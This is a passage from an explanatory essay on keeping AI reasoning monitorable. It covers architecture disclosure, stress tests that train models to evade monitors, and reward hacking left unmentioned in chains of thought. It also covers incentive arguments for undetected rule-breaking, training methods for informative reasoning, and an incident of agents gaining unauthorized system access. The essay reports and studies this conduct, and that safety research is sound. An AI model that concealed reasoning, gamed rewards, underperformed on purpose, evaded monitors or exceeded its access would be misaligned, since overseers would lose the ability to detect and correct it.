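Architecture needs separate attention because a new design can move reasoning out of the text that monitors read. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends that companies report opaque serial depth, which measures the longest hidden chain of computation between readable points. Companies could report it as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth to reveal less about their designs. An outside evaluator would verify the figure, perhaps by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims.

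The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model from six months earlier, including research prototypes that a company never releases. Abandoning an unsuitable architecture costs less at the prototype stage than after a company has built a product around it.

Redwood Research asks companies to disclose when agents share saved activations and to publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability. It doesn't propose a fixed limit on depth. Such a limit could mislead, since depth doesn't show how a model uses its hidden steps. It could also miss communication between agents, which could exchange information by sharing some of their saved activations instead of writing messages, while adding little to the measured depth.

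The proposal also includes stress tests in which a model has to complete a harmful side task without being caught. Testers first tell the model to evade the monitor, then optimize the prompt, and finally train the model to evade it better. The training matters because a model that is only given instructions might deliberately underperform.

Developers can also accept the "monitorability tax" of running a smaller model that thinks for longer. But a long chain of thought helps a monitor only if training hasn't taught the model to leave out what the monitor needs.

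### Leaving the reasoning out of the grade

OpenAI has a policy against grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning. If a model earns more reward for reasoning that looks honest, it can raise its score either by behaving better or by misbehaving without mentioning it. When a monitor then finds no misbehavior in the chain of thought, that is weaker evidence that the model behaved well.

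In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken this policy. An automated check showed that rewards had depended on the reasoning in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. This uncertainty is reasonable, since OpenAI's evaluations had barely detected any effect in the earlier experiment, in which researchers trained a model to avoid certain topics in its reasoning.

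Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the task or its grading, in a small training run that was not part of any production model. According to the passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

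If the model starts with 100 hacks and we treat the 26% rise as a rise in their number, a monitor then has 126 hacks to catch.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

An overseer who counted only the hacks that the model mentioned would see a decline of about 10%, although hacking had increased. Google also looked at a comparable run with the reasoning hidden. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that grading the text caused the decline. It was one small run, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a large model.

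*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* shows that training against a monitor can make a model's reasoning less open even when the monitor reads only outputs. The same weights produce the answer and the reasoning, so a habit learned for the answer can spread to the reasoning. Reasoning that avoids a forbidden subject may also make an acceptable answer more likely, and training then strengthens both. Two countermeasures improved monitorability in two of three test settings, with task performance that matched or exceeded that of regular training.

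A common technique for stabilizing training may have a similar effect. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at UK AISI, compared two runs in which models learned to exploit flaws in a coding environment despite instructions not to. One run included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its original probabilities. The model trained with the penalty wrote reasoning that didn't match its behavior, while the other model's reasoning did match. A plausible explanation is that the original model would seldom write about cheating, so the penalty discouraged candid reasoning, but two runs are too few to establish this.

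Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, gives a more general argument based on incentives. A model gets a reward R for completing a task and a penalty C if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Let p_v be its chance of completing the task if it breaks the rule, p_h its chance if it doesn't, and d the chance of detection. Breaking the rule pays when

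`p_v·R − d·C > p_h·R`

Suppose the reward for success, R, is 1, the penalty for a detected violation, C, is 2, and breaking the rule raises the chance of success from 50% to 90%. The model gets more reward on average by breaking the rule whenever the monitor catches fewer than 20% of violations. Below that rate, training favors both the violation and anything that makes detection less likely. It also favors reasoning that excuses breaking the rule, even when nobody grades the reasoning, because such reasoning leads to more reward than reasoning that doesn't.

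A better monitor or a larger penalty can reverse the inequality. But Baum argues that training also improves the model's ability to evade the monitor, so developers would have to keep improving the monitor. Separate safety training may also fail if the model learns to follow the rules only in situations that resemble that training.

### Training for informative reasoning

Leaving the chain of thought alone may therefore not be enough. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) add a training stage that rewards reasoning that is informative about the output. This stage uses no monitor and no labels of good or bad behavior. Their earlier work, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, used a similar reward but also trained against a monitor.

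For each prompt x, the model produces several pairs of reasoning z and output o. The reward asks how much more probable an output is after its own reasoning than after the other samples' reasoning:

`r_i = (1/|o_i|) · [ ln π(o_i | x, z_i) − ln( (1/n) Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k) ) ]`

Here π is the model's probability, |o_i| is the length of the output in tokens, and n is the number of samples. Suppose there are four samples and the first output is one token long. Its probability is 0.80 after its own chain of thought and 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 after the other three. These average 0.25, so the reward is ln(0.80/0.25) ≈ 1.16. If all four chains of thought were filler and gave the output the same probability, the reward would be zero.

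With this reward alone, the model could develop a private code, such as writing "blue" for one output and "green" for another, which would be informative but useless to a reader. To discourage this, the researchers penalize changes in which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning. This penalizes the model for giving "blue" a meaning it did not have before. The penalty applies to the output tokens, so the model can still write different reasoning, unlike with a KL penalty that also covers the reasoning. The researchers also cap the reward for the most informative quarter of the samples, so training concentrates on the rest.

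They tried the method on models whose reasoning they had deliberately damaged. In a coding test, a Qwen model had learned to pass the visible tests with bad code while hiding this from a monitor. In a customer-support test, GPT-OSS-120B had learned from synthetic documents to conceal product defects without revealing this in its reasoning.

| Test and measure | Damaged model | After training |
|---|---|---|
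| Coding: solutions that cheat on the tests | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding: correct solutions | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Coding: cheating caught by the monitor | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Coding: other solutions wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Support: denials when a product has a defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Support: denials caught by the monitor | 39.5% | 93.1% |

In the coding test, the model cheated much less, though the monitor still missed most of the cheating that remained. Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all solutions to about 17%. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the improvement, because a model rewarded simply for writing more produced reasoning of similar length, and the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheating.

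The coding model improved mainly by changing its behavior. The researchers found that it shifted toward reasoning that had already led the damaged model to correct code. They call this replacement, as opposed to revelation, in which a model keeps its behavior but describes it more openly. Replacement is welcome here, but because the method changes decisions as well as making them visible, a developer would have to check that other behavior hadn't gotten worse.

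Another experiment examined the tradeoff between readable reasoning and token use. The team first trained GPT-OSS-120B to use fewer reasoning tokens, and its average monitorability on graduate-level science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method recovered 56.3% of that loss while keeping 80.2% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 23.6% of the loss. A simple reward for length was competitive with their method, so the method mattered less here than in the coding test.

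On three safety benchmarks, the method also made undamaged models more predictable. A Qwen monitor's accuracy at distinguishing safe from unsafe continuations, averaged over the two classes, rose by 5 to 11 percentage points. Probes improved too, which suggests the training changed the activations as well as the text.

The reward formula gives zero when every sample leads to the same output, whatever the chains of thought contain, because none of them can make that output more probable than the others do. The method therefore does little to encourage a model to disclose an influence that acts the same way every time. A constant bias in medical diagnosis, for example, could stay hidden even if the reasoning became very informative about the differences between samples.

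Anwar and colleagues also leave open whether the gains would survive further training or a model that deliberately tried to evade a monitor. They have not extended the method to agents that take many steps, for which sampling and scoring alternatives would take more computation. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tests other recipes, including one that trains on another language model's judgments. This reintroduces a grader, and a model might learn to satisfy that grader without becoming easier for others to monitor.

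### Preparing for the loss of readable reasoning

If readable reasoning deteriorates despite these efforts, overseers will need other evidence. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AISI report on this problem by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (May 2026), draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, nonprofits and universities. It recommends that developers track and report changes, design systems so that existing ways of inspecting them still work, and invest in new methods as fallbacks.

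The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could deteriorate. Some involve chains of thought, but others would affect oversight even if the overseer never read them. A model that recognizes a test may behave better in the test than in use. An agent that now stores its memories as text could store them as vectors instead. It could also keep learning between sessions, so the model in use would no longer exactly match the one people tested. Designing systems to preserve oversight could include keeping agents' memories, and their messages to each other, in words.

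Monitoring actions is the most available fallback. The executive summary in Taylor (2026) describes it as a minimum safeguard that is insufficient on its own. It works best when a harmful action is obviously incriminating. In the Astra estimate, a monitor that could read only the agent's actions missed nearly half of the sabotage. Developers can compensate by restricting what an agent may do or by checking more actions before they take effect, but both slow useful work.

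Tools for reading activations could add to this minimum. Some developers already use simple probes, but more general methods are still experimental, and Taylor reports that they are not mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. A developer who waited for written reasoning to fail before investing in these tools would have no working version of either for a time.

Another option is to train models to be more forthcoming, for example by confessing to misconduct after a task. Many of the experts thought such training could become a central part of oversight if developers put enough effort into it. They disagreed about whether it would carry over from training to real use. A model might learn to confess in situations that look like tests and stay silent elsewhere. Confessions also can't help much when a model isn't aware of the fault, such as a backdoor that makes it behave badly only in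 response to a particular trigger.

The weakening AISI has since measured makes the recommendation to invest in fallbacks more urgent, but it doesn't show that any fallback will be ready in time.

### Cost and competition

All these proposals have drawbacks. Iterated amplification uses many model runs and a person's time to answer one question, so it needs distillation to be practical. Process supervision needs people to label steps, or a reward model that imitates those people and may have errors the trained model can exploit. Readable reasoning uses tokens, and a company that rejects a more efficient architecture to keep reasoning readable may lose customers to one that adopts it.

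Some design choices that preserve oversight seem to require only modest sacrifices at present. Avoiding looped designs, for example, would mean giving up a useful but limited saving in training computation. The token results from Anwar and colleagues also suggest that developers can keep much of the benefit of shorter reasoning while recovering some of what monitors lost. Developers would find it harder to forgo a new architecture that offered much larger gains.

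Restrictions on architecture and grading can delay the loss of readable reasoning but may not prevent it, because no similar bargain exists for better pretraining.

Competition makes companies less willing to accept even a modest burden, since they can't be sure that their rivals will accept it too. Independent reports on architecture would help by letting companies check whether others were moving toward hidden reasoning, but rivals might also learn from them that a new design works. Redwood Research accepts that its proposal would involve sharing some intellectual property and argues that the public interest justifies it. Competitors could use published chains of thought as training data, so *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes giving outside evaluators access without requiring companies to publish the text.

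*Suspicious Minds* (Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter, 2026) argues that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinize AI. It cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's internal agents spent several days gaining unauthorized access to systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A company that saves computation by giving up readable reasoning may have more trouble finding out why its agents did something like this and which other agents might do the same.

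A strict rule could still exclude a better safety method. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives this as a reason not to preserve written reasoning in its current form unconditionally, since training directly on reasoning steps might improve a model's behavior enough to outweigh the loss of monitorability. To judge this, a developer needs a measure of behavior that doesn't depend on the trained reasoning. In Google's small run, a measure based on the reasoning text would have shown hacking going down.
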